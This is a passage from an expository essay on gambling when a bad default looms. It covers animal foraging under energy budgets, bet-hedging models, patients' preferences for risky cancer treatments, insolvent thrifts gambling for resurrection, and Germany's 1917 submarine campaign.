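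It is also unclear how much the juncos knew about the stations. Each bird had 40 trials a day for three days, and the first 16 each day were forced, half of them at the variable station. Many birds behaved similarly on all three days, which suggests they had settled on a preference after only eight visits to the variable station. Kacelnik and Bateson calculate that a bird would need to remember 96 visits to estimate the chance of a large meal to within ten percentage points. By the same formula, eight visits give a margin of error of about 35 points. According to later theoretical work by John McNamara, this kind of uncertainty generally makes gambling less worthwhile.

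### Pea roots in two pots

Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea plants show risk sensitivity*, looked for the same pattern in pea plants, which have no brain. They split each plant's roots between two pots. Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* reports that in a preliminary experiment the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. In the main experiments, both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level was steady in one and varied in the other. The researchers weighed the roots after three months, according to The Scientist's *Evidence of risk assessment in plants reported*. The plants had grown more roots in the variable pot when the average level was low, and more in the steady pot when it was high.

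The researchers had reason to expect this because they had grown other plants at various constant nutrient levels and found an S-shaped relationship between nutrients and the plants' success. An S-curve is convex at low levels and concave at high ones, so variation should help a badly fed plant and hurt a well-fed one.

Houston and Rosenström accept that the peas respond to variation, but not that the response is optimal. The energy-budget rule assumes that only the total amount of food matters. A bird that finds one seed and then seven ends the day with the same eight seeds as a bird that finds seven and then one. But a plant changes shape as it grows, so it will probably turn out differently if rich soil comes before poor soil than if the order is reversed. An S-curve measured at constant nutrient levels therefore does not show what a plant gains when those levels change. Dener and colleagues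 were also cautious, suggesting that the pattern might come partly from the way roots respond to nitrogen, through mechanisms that did not necessarily evolve to cope with variance.

### How the rule has fared in reviews

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies covering 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. Nineteen of these varied the amount of food and manipulated the animals' energy budgets. Fourteen found at least some shift towards the variable option when budgets fell, but only eight found a complete switch from one clear preference to the other. They suspected the real record was worse, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish.

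In a 2013 review, Kacelnik and El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies, and the share of failures had risen over time. They also argued that no one should have expected the earlier experiments to support the rule, mostly because the predictions assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities.

The rule best predicted the choices of small birds such as juncos and sparrows. It mostly failed with pigeons, jays, starlings and rats. In a 1959 experiment, rats did the reverse of what it predicts, showing no preference when food came slowly and choosing the variable option when it came quickly. Body size could explain some of this. A pigeon can live for long periods at 75–80% of its normal weight, so it does not have to reach a threshold by nightfall and has no reason to gamble. However, the bird studies that varied delays all used larger species, so it is hard to separate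 the effect of size from the effect of varying delays.

The order of an animal's choices is also a problem for the energy-budget rule. A bird with a negative budget that gambles and gets one seed is further behind, so it should gamble again. If it gets seven, it may no longer need to gamble. Rats, monkeys and people often do the opposite, repeating a gamble after a win and abandoning it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström point out that the rule never predicts giving up the variable option after a loss.

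Defenders of the theory can answer that many of these experiments tested the wrong model. Shrews, for example, can starve at any time of day. If an animal's reserves must never run out and its average intake is positive, avoiding variance is always the best policy. Reproduction can add a second threshold above survival. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A steady food source that guarantees only survival is therefore worth 5, a moderately variable source that guarantees survival and allows breeding half the time is worth 6, and a highly variable source with equal chances of breeding and death is worth 3.5. This model could explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred the middle of three levels of variance. But it also predicts gambling on both positive and negative energy budgets, and Kacelnik and Bateson complain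 that a theory with so many versions is very hard to refute.

The arithmetic is sound when the threshold and the odds are known. Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, used the foraging rule to assign teams of robots to tasks with minimum requirements. In 100 simulated problems, the rule generally gave a better chance of success than methods that ignored variance or always avoided it. Unlike a junco, however, their program was given the requirements and the probabilities.

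### What explains the choices better

Animals almost always prefer a variable delay before food to a fixed one with the same average, whatever their energy budget. Some even accept a longer average wait. In one experiment, birds could wait 20 seconds for food or take an even chance of waiting 2.5 or 60.5 seconds for the same amount. They chose the variable delay more often, although it averaged 31.5 seconds and so brought in less food over time.

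Kacelnik and Bateson explain this through learning. An animal connects a signal with food when the food arrives, and the connection is much stronger after a short wait. If its strength is proportional to one divided by the delay, the fixed option has a strength of 1/20, or 0.05. The variable option has the average of 1/2.5 and 1/60.5, which is about 0.21, and nearly all of that comes from the short waits. On this account, the birds prefer the variable option because of how they learn, not because the spread helps them survive.

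One explanation for choices between amounts of food is Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference an animal can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Suppose an animal's memory of an amount has an error with a standard deviation of 40% of that amount, as estimated for starlings, and that it recalls one value for each station and picks the larger. Given the juncos' options, it would choose the variable station about 43% of the time, because it would almost never remember one seed as more than four but would sometimes remember seven as fewer than four. This mild caution is close to what the juncos showed at 19°C, and it requires no threshold. But it cannot explain why the juncos chose the variable station 60% of the time in the cold.

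The memory model also predicts a preference for the steady option whenever the variable option gives one of two equally likely amounts and has the same average. Houston and Rosenström list experiments in which pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes and people preferred the variable option under those conditions. They conclude that no simple general theory explains the evidence.

Small details of an experiment can also change the result. Rhesus macaques often gamble in the laboratory, but avoided variance when foraging in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans gambled when experimenters hid food under one of several cups, but were indifferent when a single cup had the same chance of covering food. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred high variance and unrelated subordinates preferred low variance. The best-supported view is that energy needs sometimes affect these choices, especially in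 small birds, but that learning, memory and the way experimenters present the options often matter more.

### A bird's gamble and a lineage's

When a junco gambles on seeds, the outcome affects only its own survival. If many juncos gamble separately, their luck averages out, and natural selection favors the behavior that leaves the most survivors on average. Bad weather can hit every member of a lineage at once, so its effects don't average out in the same way.

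A type of plant that triples its numbers in a wet year and halves them in a dry one, with equal chances of each, has an average growth factor of 1.75. A steadier type might grow by a factor of 1.5 every year. If each plant had independent weather, a large population of the variable type would grow about 269-fold in ten years, compared with 58-fold for the steady type. If all the plants share the same weather, and five of the ten years are wet, the variable type grows less than eightfold. Growth multiplies from year to year, so a lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its growth factors, which bad years sharply reduce. Biologists call it bet-hedging when a lineage gives up some average growth to reduce variation from year to year.

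In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024) ask when a gambling type can still spread. Their model starts with one mutant in a population of fixed size. At each step, one individual may replace another. If the two are of different types, the replacement happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the payoff of the individual that would take over the place minus the payoff of the one that would lose it. Residents always have a payoff of 0, while the mutant has one payoff in good environments and another in bad ones. The mutant takes over if its descendants replace every resident.

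The table applies their formulas to a population of 100 in which good and bad environments are equally common. A mutant identical to the residents would have a 1% chance of taking over.

| Mutant's payoffs (bad, good) | Average payoff | Chance of takeover, environment almost never changes | Chance of takeover, environment changes constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
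| −7, +5 | −1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| +1, +1 | +1 | 63% | 63% |
| −5, +7 | +1 | 50% | 1.7% |

Variable payoffs help a mutant that is worse than the residents on average and harm one that is better. The better mutant should even accept a lower average payoff to avoid the variation, since a steady payoff of 0.8 would give it a 55% chance of replacing the residents, more than it has with payoffs of −5 and +7. The worse mutant does well only when environments last a long time. If it appears in a good period, its descendants can then replace all the residents before conditions worsen. When the environment changes constantly, its chance is only half that of a mutant identical to the residents.

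Calvo and colleagues also find that a gambling mutant can do well even when conditions change quickly, provided the good environment is more common than the bad one. If the good environment is rarer, gambling helps only when conditions change slowly enough for the mutant to take over the population during a good period.

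## Risky treatments for fatal illness

Patients with a fatal illness can have good reasons to accept a dangerous treatment, but often the reason is simply that the treatment is better on average. People often speak of these patients as if they had nothing to lose by gambling, like a junco that will die overnight unless it finds more food than an average meal.

Suppose an operation kills 30% of patients and gives the others ten more years. A patient who refuses it will live for one more year. Patients who have the operation live seven more years on average, so even a cautious patient should have it. If she values survival at the square root of its length, a concave curve, the operation is worth as much to her as 4.9 certain years.

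Now suppose she must choose between exactly two years of life and a drug that gives either half a year or three and a half years, with equal chances. Both options average two years. On the square-root curve, the drug is worth about 20 certain months, less than the 24 she would get without it, so she should refuse it. However, she might want to live to a particular date. If her daughter is getting married in three years, only the drug gives her a chance of being there, and that chance is even.

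### What patients say they would choose

In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) gave 150 cancer patients choices like the one about the drug. According to psalber's *What is the Value of Hope in Cancer Care?* (2012), 47 had breast cancer, 20 had advanced melanoma and the rest had other solid tumors. In the breast cancer scenario, patients could choose between 18 certain months of survival and a treatment with the same stated average and a 10% chance of living at least four years. In the melanoma scenario, they could choose between two certain years and a treatment with a 20% chance of living at least four and a half. Healio's *Survey* (2012) reports that 83% chose the gamble in the breast cancer scenario, about 70% in the melanoma scenario and 77% overall.

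In the USC Schaeffer Center's *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2012), Lakdawalla suggests that patients with a short life expectancy "may have less to lose". The survey cannot test that explanation because it had no comparison group without cancer. *Should we consider including a value for 'hope' as an additional benefit* (Peasgood, Mukuria and colleagues, 2022) cites a separate survey in which 53% of the general public would give up some average survival for a chance of a good outcome. That is lower than the 77% in the cancer survey, but the questions were different.

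Peasgood and colleagues also point out that patients could not calculate the average of the gamble, because "four years or more" has no upper limit. A patient who imagines the luckiest tenth living for ten years instead of five would put the average six months higher, which makes the gamble the better treatment for her. The survey stated that the averages were equal, but nobody knows whether patients believed it.

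Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the research, and the two hopeful treatments were modeled on drugs it sold. Diane Meier, director of the Center to Advance Palliative Care, told Healio that this made the conclusions suspect. She added that properly informed patients rarely choose such gambles, and that the survey left out quality of life.

Later surveys partly support this. Shafrin and colleagues asked 84 lung cancer patients to choose between a treatment with a fixed length of survival and one with variable survival averaging 30 months. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Zaim, Redekop and Uyl-de Groot, 2023) reports that 65.5% of the patients preferred the variable treatment when average survival was equal, compared with 40.8% of physicians. Patients valued the variable treatment as much as about 42 months of fixed survival, while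 physicians valued it as much as 29 months.

Shafrin's group fitted the patients' answers with a slightly convex value curve, survival raised to the power 1.39. On that curve, the drug in the example above is worth about two years and three months. The same group later calculated that this preference for a wider spread of outcomes would add 0.039 years of healthy life to the value of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug for lung cancer, on top of an average gain of 0.66. The wider spread therefore added only about 6%, even with the patients' stated preferences taken at face value.

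For *The Value of Hope* (2020), Hauber, Penrod and colleagues surveyed 200 lung cancer patients and 102 physicians. Patients cared more than twice as much about adding 34 months to best-case survival as about adding six months to median survival, while physicians cared more about the median gain. This is weak evidence that patients prefer higher variance. If the luckiest 15% of patients each gain 34 months, average survival rises by about five months, so a patient who cared only about the average would also want that gain. Two of the four authors worked for Bristol Myers Squibb.

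In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues asked 200 current and former cancer patients to compare treatments with the same average survival but different chances of living ten years. Respondents valued a 5% chance of living that long about $6,000 more than no chance, and a 10% chance about $12,400 more, but they valued a 20% chance less than no chance.

If average survival is two years, a 5% chance of ten years leaves the other patients with about 19 months each, a 10% chance leaves them with about 13, and a 20% chance leaves them with about one. Participants rarely chose the treatment with a 20% chance, according to ISPOR's *How Much Is Hope Worth?* They were willing to give up some of the time they could otherwise count on for a small chance of a long life, but not nearly all of it. Preferences differed sharply between participants, and one group liked the gambles less as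 the chance of long survival rose.

### Why someone might take the gamble

One possible reason is that a better treatment may arrive. Suppose patients who take the drug in the example and live for three and a half years have a one-in-ten chance of benefiting from a new cure that gives them ten more years. This adds half a year to the drug's average, which makes it better than two certain years even for someone who cares only about average survival. *The Option Value of Innovative Treatments* (2017) estimates that the chance of surviving until the next innovation added between 5% and 18% to the conventional value of nivolumab. Patients may consider this chance even when a survey does not mention it.

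Peasgood and colleagues suggest other explanations. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so a 10% chance may feel like more than 10%. They may also fear regretting that they never tried for the best outcome. Hope can also make the remaining months better, though it can make them worse if it is disappointed. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* gives the example of Liza, who hopes for a cure and starts a long medical degree instead of spending more time with her family and friends. When she learns that she will soon die, she regrets that choice.

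The value curve might also really be convex for people in very poor health. *Risk Preferences Over Health* (Mulligan, Baid and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,144 Americans to choose between gambles and certain outcomes for their health, on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (perfect health). On average, people sought risk below 0.485 and avoided it above. This is the same S-shape that researchers found in pea plants. However, respondents imagined a year of illness followed by full recovery, so none of them was weighing an early death. The researchers also had to exclude 397 people, most of whom had always chosen the gamble or always the certain option.

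### Transplants for breast cancer

In the 1990s, doctors acted on the belief that a bad prognosis justifies a drastic treatment. Chemotherapy kills cancer cells, but it also kills the bone marrow cells that make blood, which limits the dose a patient can survive. Doctors therefore removed some of the patient's marrow or blood stem cells, gave a much higher dose, and then returned the cells so that the marrow could recover. Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, call high doses of effective chemotherapy compelling if doctors can deliver them safely.

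Women whose breast cancer had spread faced a bad default. *Conventional-Dose Chemotherapy Compared with High-Dose Chemotherapy plus Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation* (Stadtmauer et al., 2000) begins by noting that fewer than 5% of them were alive ten years after the spread was found. Several small trials in the late 1980s had reported promising results with stem-cell transplants, and many patients and doctors concluded that waiting for better evidence made no sense. By about 1997, according to CancerNetwork, breast cancer had become the most common reason for this kind of transplant in North America. Tens of thousands of women had one that decade, most of them outside randomized trials.

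The early trials had no comparison groups, and doctors tended to offer transplants to women whose cancer had already responded to ordinary chemotherapy. Suppose that 56% of women respond and live for 26 months on ordinary treatment, while the rest live for 10. The average is about 19 months. If the women who respond have transplants and live for 24 months, the transplant seems to add five months compared with that average, but it actually shortens these women's lives by two months.

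Much of the encouraging randomized evidence came from Werner Bezwoda of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He reported in 1995 that high-dose chemotherapy lengthened the lives of women with metastatic breast cancer. In 1999 he reported a benefit for women whose cancer had not yet visibly spread but was likely to return. According to CancerNetwork, the second trial compared a conventional combination of drugs with two high-dose cycles followed by stem-cell transplants. American investigators went to Johannesburg in early 2000 to check the records and could not verify the results. Bezwoda admitted misrepresenting them, and the university dismissed him. The journal that published his 1995 paper retracted it in 2001.

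In a trial published in 2000, Stadtmauer and colleagues first gave conventional chemotherapy to 553 women with metastatic breast cancer. It worked at least partly in 310. The researchers then randomly assigned 110 of these women to a transplant and 89 to further conventional chemotherapy. Both groups consisted of women who had responded to the initial chemotherapy, so neither started with an advantage.

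| Result | Transplant | Conventional chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 24 months | 26 months |
| Alive after three years | 32% | 38% |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 9.6 months | 9.0 months |
| Alive after three years without progression | 6% | 12% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Stadtmauer and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a doubling of median survival, so it could have missed a small benefit, though women had accepted transplants in the hope of a large one. If we treat three-year survival as a simple proportion, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 19 percentage points worse with a transplant to 7 points better.

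The trial's figures also weaken the argument that a transplant was worth choosing for its higher variance. Some women might have accepted a higher risk of early death for a better chance of long survival, but the share alive after three years was no higher with a transplant, nor was the share alive without progression.

Transplants caused more side effects, although these were generally short-lived, and one woman died from the treatment. The Canadian study *Randomized trial of high-dose chemotherapy with autologous peripheral-blood stem-cell support* (2008) randomized 224 women, and CancerNetwork reports that it found no survival benefit and a higher risk of death from treatment. In another trial that CancerNetwork describes, women given the higher dose had a worse quality of life after three months but not after a year. Even a few bad months matter to a woman with about two years to live,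 because three months is an eighth of her remaining time.

### What a bad prognosis cannot tell you

Suppose a transplant would take the equivalent of two good months from a woman and has some probability p of giving her five extra years. It is worth having on average if p is more than 2/60, or about 3.3%. Her prognosis is a forecast of how she will do without the transplant, so it can't be used to estimate p, which depends on what high doses do to the cancer. If p is zero, the transplant is a mistake even if she has very little time left.

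The default was just as bleak for patients with advanced lung cancer, but immunotherapy gave them a real chance of living much longer. In two randomized trials that Hauber and colleagues cite, 17% of patients who took nivolumab were alive after three years, compared with 8% of those who took the older drug docetaxel. Doctors knew about this chance because they had compared the treatments, and could not have inferred it from the poor prognosis.

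A patient with a short prognosis has "less to lose" in the sense that she has less time left. This limit resembles a floor on her losses, but reaching it means losing all the time she has. If she has two months left and an ineffective treatment keeps her in the hospital for both, she has lost all of that time. She may also value each remaining month more because she has so few, just as the poorer player in Bernoulli's example valued each ducat more.

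A safer treatment can be the better choice for some patients even when the riskier one has a better average outcome. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery could offer a longer life expectancy than radiation but carried a risk of immediate death. The patients were quite averse to that risk. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, they found that radiation was the better choice for several patients.

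### The case for access to unproven drugs

Patients with a fatal illness shouldn't always wait for proof that a treatment works, because a drug that needs three more years of trials can't help someone who will die in one. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, would add two years if it did, and would take away one good month either way. On average, the patient would gain 1.4 months, so she can reasonably take it even if she has no liking for risk. Since she bears the side effects herself, there is also a strong argument for letting her decide. If the chance of success were below about 4%, however, the drug would do more harm than good on average. A drug she can stop after the first bad scan is also a better bet than a transplant, which she can't undo.

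In the United States, the Right to Try Act of 2018 gives this argument legal force. It applies to patients with a life-threatening illness who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial. They do not need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seek a drug from its manufacturer if the drug has passed an initial safety trial. But the law does not require the manufacturer to supply the drug or an insurer to pay for it. Before the act, the FDA was already approving about 99% of requests under an older program, expanded access, so its permission was rarely the main obstacle.

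Few patients appear to have used the federal law. It has given patients somewhat more freedom to choose, but there is no good evidence so far that it has helped them live longer. Manufacturers must tell the FDA each year how many patients they treated and what serious side effects occurred. Without a comparison group, these reports cannot show whether the patients lived longer than they would have otherwise.

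The strongest objection to wide access is that it can harm patients who fall ill later. If everyone can get a treatment outside a trial, fewer people have a reason to enter one, and doctors may not learn for years whether it works. Stadtmauer's trial randomized fewer than 200 women, while tens of thousands had transplants elsewhere. A drug company can reduce this conflict by reserving early access for patients who do not qualify for its trials.

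Paying for unproven drugs is a separate question from permitting them. In the survey by Lakdawalla and colleagues, patients would pay an average of about $54,000 for the hopeful treatment. psalber reports that the richest quarter would pay ten times as much as the poorest, although income made no difference to which treatment they preferred. If insurers covered these treatments, other people would bear much of the cost. Peasgood and colleagues add that paying extra for a wide spread of outcomes would give companies less reason to find out which patients benefit, because uncertainty would raise the price.

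## Insolvent banks and leaders losing a war

The owners of a failing bank can leave much of the damage to others, unlike a patient who takes an unproven drug and suffers its side effects herself. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its debts. Once the owners' stake is gone, any further losses fall on the bank's creditors.

Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and debts of 100. If it closes today, its creditors get 90 and its owners get nothing. The owners could instead make a risky investment that turns the assets into 120 with probability 0.3 and into 60 otherwise.

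| | Bank closes now | Gamble succeeds (30%) | Gamble fails (70%) | Average with the gamble | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 20 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Creditors | 90 | 100 | 60 | 72 | −18 |
| Total | 90 | 120 | 60 | 78 | −12 |

The gamble lowers the total from 90 to 78 on average, but the owners gain 6 because they keep the surplus if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The creditors lose 18. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, since only an unlikely success would save the owners' position. The owners gain only because the outcomes vary, since a certain 78 would leave them with nothing.

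A healthier bank would turn the same bet down. If its assets are 115 and the bet gains 30 with probability 0.3 and loses 30 otherwise, its owners would exchange a certain 15 for an average of 13.5. They would accept the bet if the assets were worth less than about 113. So a bank can have reason to gamble while it is still solvent, if its owners have little of their own money left to lose. Capital requirements, which make owners keep a larger stake in the bank, are partly a response to this.

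The creditors in the example would do better to pay the owners 10 to close the bank. The owners would get more than the 6 they expect from the gamble, and the creditors would save 18. Alert creditors could also demand their money back or refuse to lend any more. Depositors with government insurance have no reason to do any of this.

### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that savers could soon withdraw and lent the money to home buyers at fixed rates for up to 30 years. When interest rates rose steeply after 1979, thrifts had to pay depositors more, but the income from their old mortgages stayed the same. A $100,000 mortgage at 8% with 25 years left is worth only about $64,000 when investors can earn 14% elsewhere. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (1997), in *History of the Eighties*, counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the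 end of 1982, with assets of $220 billion. That count uses book values, which ignore most of the old mortgages' loss of value.

The government then made gambling easier. In 1980 Congress raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, and in 1982 it let thrifts put much more money into commercial loans and property. Regulators lowered capital requirements and loosened the accounting rules. An insolvent thrift could attract deposits from across the country by offering a high rate, and insured savers did not need to ask what it did with the money. If the bank in the example had insured deposits, its depositors would get 100 whatever happened, and the gamble would raise the insurer's average cost from 10 to 28.

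Closing the insolvent thrifts would have stopped this, but doing so in 1983 would have cost the insurer roughly $25 billion, and it had only about $6 billion in reserves. Regulators left many open and hoped they would recover. This was also a gamble, made with public money, but it was not absurd, since interest rates fell after 1982 and some thrifts became profitable again. Others used the time to grow. The industry's assets increased by 56% between 1982 and 1985, and much of the new money went into property development in places such as Texas, where prices later collapsed.

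Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the final cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The total was about six times the estimate for 1983. A regional recession and fraud added to the increase along with gambling, but closing these thrifts early would have kept many of them from making the loans that failed.

A thrift's ownership affected the risks it took. Some thrifts had shareholders, who would keep the profits from a successful gamble. Others were mutuals, which nominally belonged to their depositors, so nobody could easily take the gains for themselves. Esty (1997), in *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership also moved into riskier assets,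 and their profits became more variable. One would expect this from limited liability, although managers who already wanted to take risks may have been the most eager to convert.

Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argue that many owners were looting their thrifts rather than gambling. Someone who hopes a loan will pay off checks the borrower and the property, but some thrifts barely did so. If the owners in the example could pay themselves a dividend of 10 before the bank failed, they would have 10 for certain, which is better than an average of 6. Looting and gambling both exploit limited liability, but a looter doesn't need variance. A high failure rate among risky thrifts therefore doesn't prove that their owners were betting on recovery.

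Earlier closure deals with both problems. Since 1991, federal law has required regulators to step in as a bank's capital runs down, and normally to close it while it still has a little left.

### Why a losing leader fights on

Political leaders don't have the limited liability that protects shareholders, but they can be in a similar position. A leader who will lose office if he accepts defeat has little reason to care how much worse the defeat becomes, and soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm from continued fighting.

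Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace leaders' willingness to continue losing wars to the way citizens try to control them. A head of government knows far more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting. Citizens cannot judge the decision itself, so they remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also punishes some leaders who made the best possible decision and were unlucky. It also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to continue when a well-informed public would stop.

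Suppose a leader would almost certainly keep his job in peacetime but would lose it after a defeat. If a war has a 30% chance of victory, he has good reason not to start it. Now suppose he started it anyway and is losing. A settlement would leave the country worse off by 20. Fighting on has a 10% chance of a victory worth 10 and a 90% chance of a defeat with a loss of 40, for an average loss of 35. The country should settle, but the leader is certain to lose office if he does and has a 10% chance of keeping it if he fights on. The citizens could remove his incentive to fight on by promising to keep any leader who settles, but a leader could then start a war knowing that he could settle and keep his job if it went badly. Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, notes that removing leaders who lose can be the best rule available to voters who know less than their leaders do,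 even though it sometimes prolongs a war.

### Gambles with the same average

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) does not assume that anyone lacks information. Even when everyone knows how the war is likely to end, a leader can prefer to gamble because his supporters cannot credibly promise to forgive a bad result. A military gamble might mean stripping one part of the front to attack elsewhere, or using an untried weapon. To isolate the effect of the spread of outcomes, the model allows each leader to choose any gamble whose average outcome equals the expected outcome of the war.

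The outcome x runs from 0, total defeat, to 1, total victory. The leader depends on a group of n people, known as the selectorate, and stays in office if more than half of them support him. Each supports him with a probability s(x) that rises in a straight line with the outcome. He cares only about staying in office, and Goemans and Fey approximate his chance of doing so as

u(x) = Φ(√n × (s(x) − ½))

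This is an S-curve, convex when the war is going badly and concave when it is going well. The curve bends because of the rule for removing the leader, not because he likes risk. The table applies the formula to a selectorate of 200 with s(x) = x.

| Expected outcome | Chance of keeping office if he accepts it | Chance if he takes an even bet on 0.2 better or 0.2 worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 46% |
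| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 54% |

A leader at 0.4 can do better still. His best gamble gives him a 65% chance of a modest success, just above 0.6, and a 35% chance of total defeat, at 0. It raises his chance of staying in office to about 62%. He would almost certainly lose his job at 0.3, so he gives up almost nothing by risking 0 instead, and accepting the larger possible loss gives him a better chance of success.

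To get him to settle, the winning side has to offer him the same 62% chance of staying in office. That takes an outcome of about 0.52, compared with the 0.40 he could expect from the fighting. Goemans and Fey assume that the winning leader needs half of what is in dispute to have an even chance of keeping his job. They prove that, with a large enough selectorate, the two sides settle if the losing leader needs less than half, and he gambles if he needs more, because no division would then satisfy both sets of supporters.

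Goemans and Fey's proof assumes that gambling does not lower the average outcome, but the leader at 0.4 gains so much from gambling that he would also accept a lower average. He would be less willing to gamble if total defeat meant execution and a narrow defeat meant retirement. Goemans and Fey leave out this difference and say a fuller model should include it.

Goemans addressed this question in an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000). An elected leader who loses a war may lose office but can usually expect to go home afterwards. A dictator with a firm grip on power can often stay in office after a modest defeat. Goemans argues that the leaders with most reason to gamble are in regimes between these two, where even a modest defeat can bring them down and no law protects them once they fall. They can expect exile, prison or death after a small defeat as well as a large one, so a large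 defeat is little worse for them. A leader's fate does seem to depend heavily on how they lose power. About 8% of leaders who leave office by regular means are exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with about 80% of those removed by rivals or rebels.

### Germany in January 1917

Goemans places Imperial Germany among these in-between regimes. It had an elected parliament, but the emperor appointed the government, and industrialists, landowners and the army strongly influenced it. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament shortly before the war. According to Goemans and Fey, Germany's rulers refused to reward workers for their sacrifices with political reform and planned to use conquered land and payments from the enemy instead. They feared that an "insufficient peace", which brought only higher taxes, would topple the monarchy. Their threshold for an acceptable outcome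 was therefore well above the country's survival.

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders did not expect to reach it. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the German war effort with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. German officials told their Austrian allies that the two countries had no prospect of success if they fought on after 1917. On 19 December, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, publicly demanded full reparation and guarantees against Prussian militarism, terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse.

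The German navy proposed unrestricted submarine warfare as a way out. Submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. The head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, forecast in December 1916 that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to seek peace within five months. Germany had tried similar campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times after protests from neutral countries, above all the United States.

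Germany's leaders expected the Americans to fight this time. Their ambassador in Washington had repeatedly warned them, and on 8 January Hindenburg told his colleagues, "We count upon war with America". They hoped to defeat Britain before American help could arrive. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines. As with the breast cancer transplants, a bad default was no evidence that the alternative would work. Bethmann Hollweg gave way on 9 January, and the emperor approved the campaign.

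The submarine campaign began on 1 February. Over the first six months the submarines sank more than 600,000 tons a month on average, about as much as the navy had forecast, but the navy was wrong about how Britain would respond. The British organized merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts, rationed shipping space and kept fighting. President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April, and about two million American soldiers had reached France by the armistice in November 1918. By then the emperor had abdicated and revolution had broken out, which the gamble was supposed to prevent.

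His generals fared better than he did. German voters elected one of them, Hindenburg, president in 1925. The soldiers who died in the two extra years of war and their families suffered most, and none of them had a say at the meeting on 9 January.

The default may also have been better than Germany's leaders believed. In March 1917, before the United States entered the war, revolution overthrew the Russian tsar. Parts of the French army mutinied that spring, and Russia made peace in March 1918. If Germany had kept restricting its submarines, it might have faced a weakened Britain and France with no American army on the way. Germany's leaders could not have counted on this in January 1917, but a leader so unsure of the default should demand good odds before giving it up irreversibly.

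### Was it a gamble on spread?

Goemans and Fey classify the campaign as a gamble that widened the range of outcomes without improving the average. The evidence from the chancellor fits this well, as does the interior minister Karl Helfferich's warning in August 1916 that he saw "nothing but catastrophe" in it. Ransom, as Myerson reports, instead thinks the decision largely resulted from overconfidence in what the submarines could do. If so, the generals miscalculated, believing the campaign would improve their average prospects. The political scientist Scott Wolford suggests that they could reasonably have expected the United States to join the war anyway, to protect its loans to Britain and France. American entry would then have been part of the default outcome, and the campaign would have done Germany much less harm on average.

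Goemans and Fey reject Wolford's kind of explanation because Wilson had just won re-election on a promise to stay out of the war, and because American officials named the submarine campaign first among their reasons for joining it. This is good evidence about American intentions but weaker evidence about what the generals believed, and they may well have held several of these beliefs at once. Ludendorff said that he did not expect to bring England to its knees and hoped only for a "sensible peace", which sounds more like an attempt to reach a threshold than confidence in victory.

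The model explains the British less well. Goemans and Fey argue that British leaders depended less on the outcome of the war because they could also win support by extending the vote. But a leader who needs less from the war can concede more. If the winner in the earlier example needed only 40% of what was in dispute, not half, for an even chance of staying in office, the model's formula would give him a 92% chance if he conceded enough to stop the loser from gambling, and about 61% if he let the loser gamble. The simpler explanation is that British leaders expected to win. General William Robertson, the head of the army, told Lloyd George in December 1916 that they would win, but warned him not to expect victory within a year.

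Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a single case they chose for its importance cannot show how often leaders behave like this. They do suggest that Germany repeated the pattern, from the attack on Verdun in 1916 to the offensives of 1918, when it launched four more assaults after the first had failed. An insolvent bank that survives a failed investment has the same reason to try another. Each failure lowers the expected outcome further below the threshold, so the decision-maker has even less of his own to lose.

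### Whether conceding costs a leader his job

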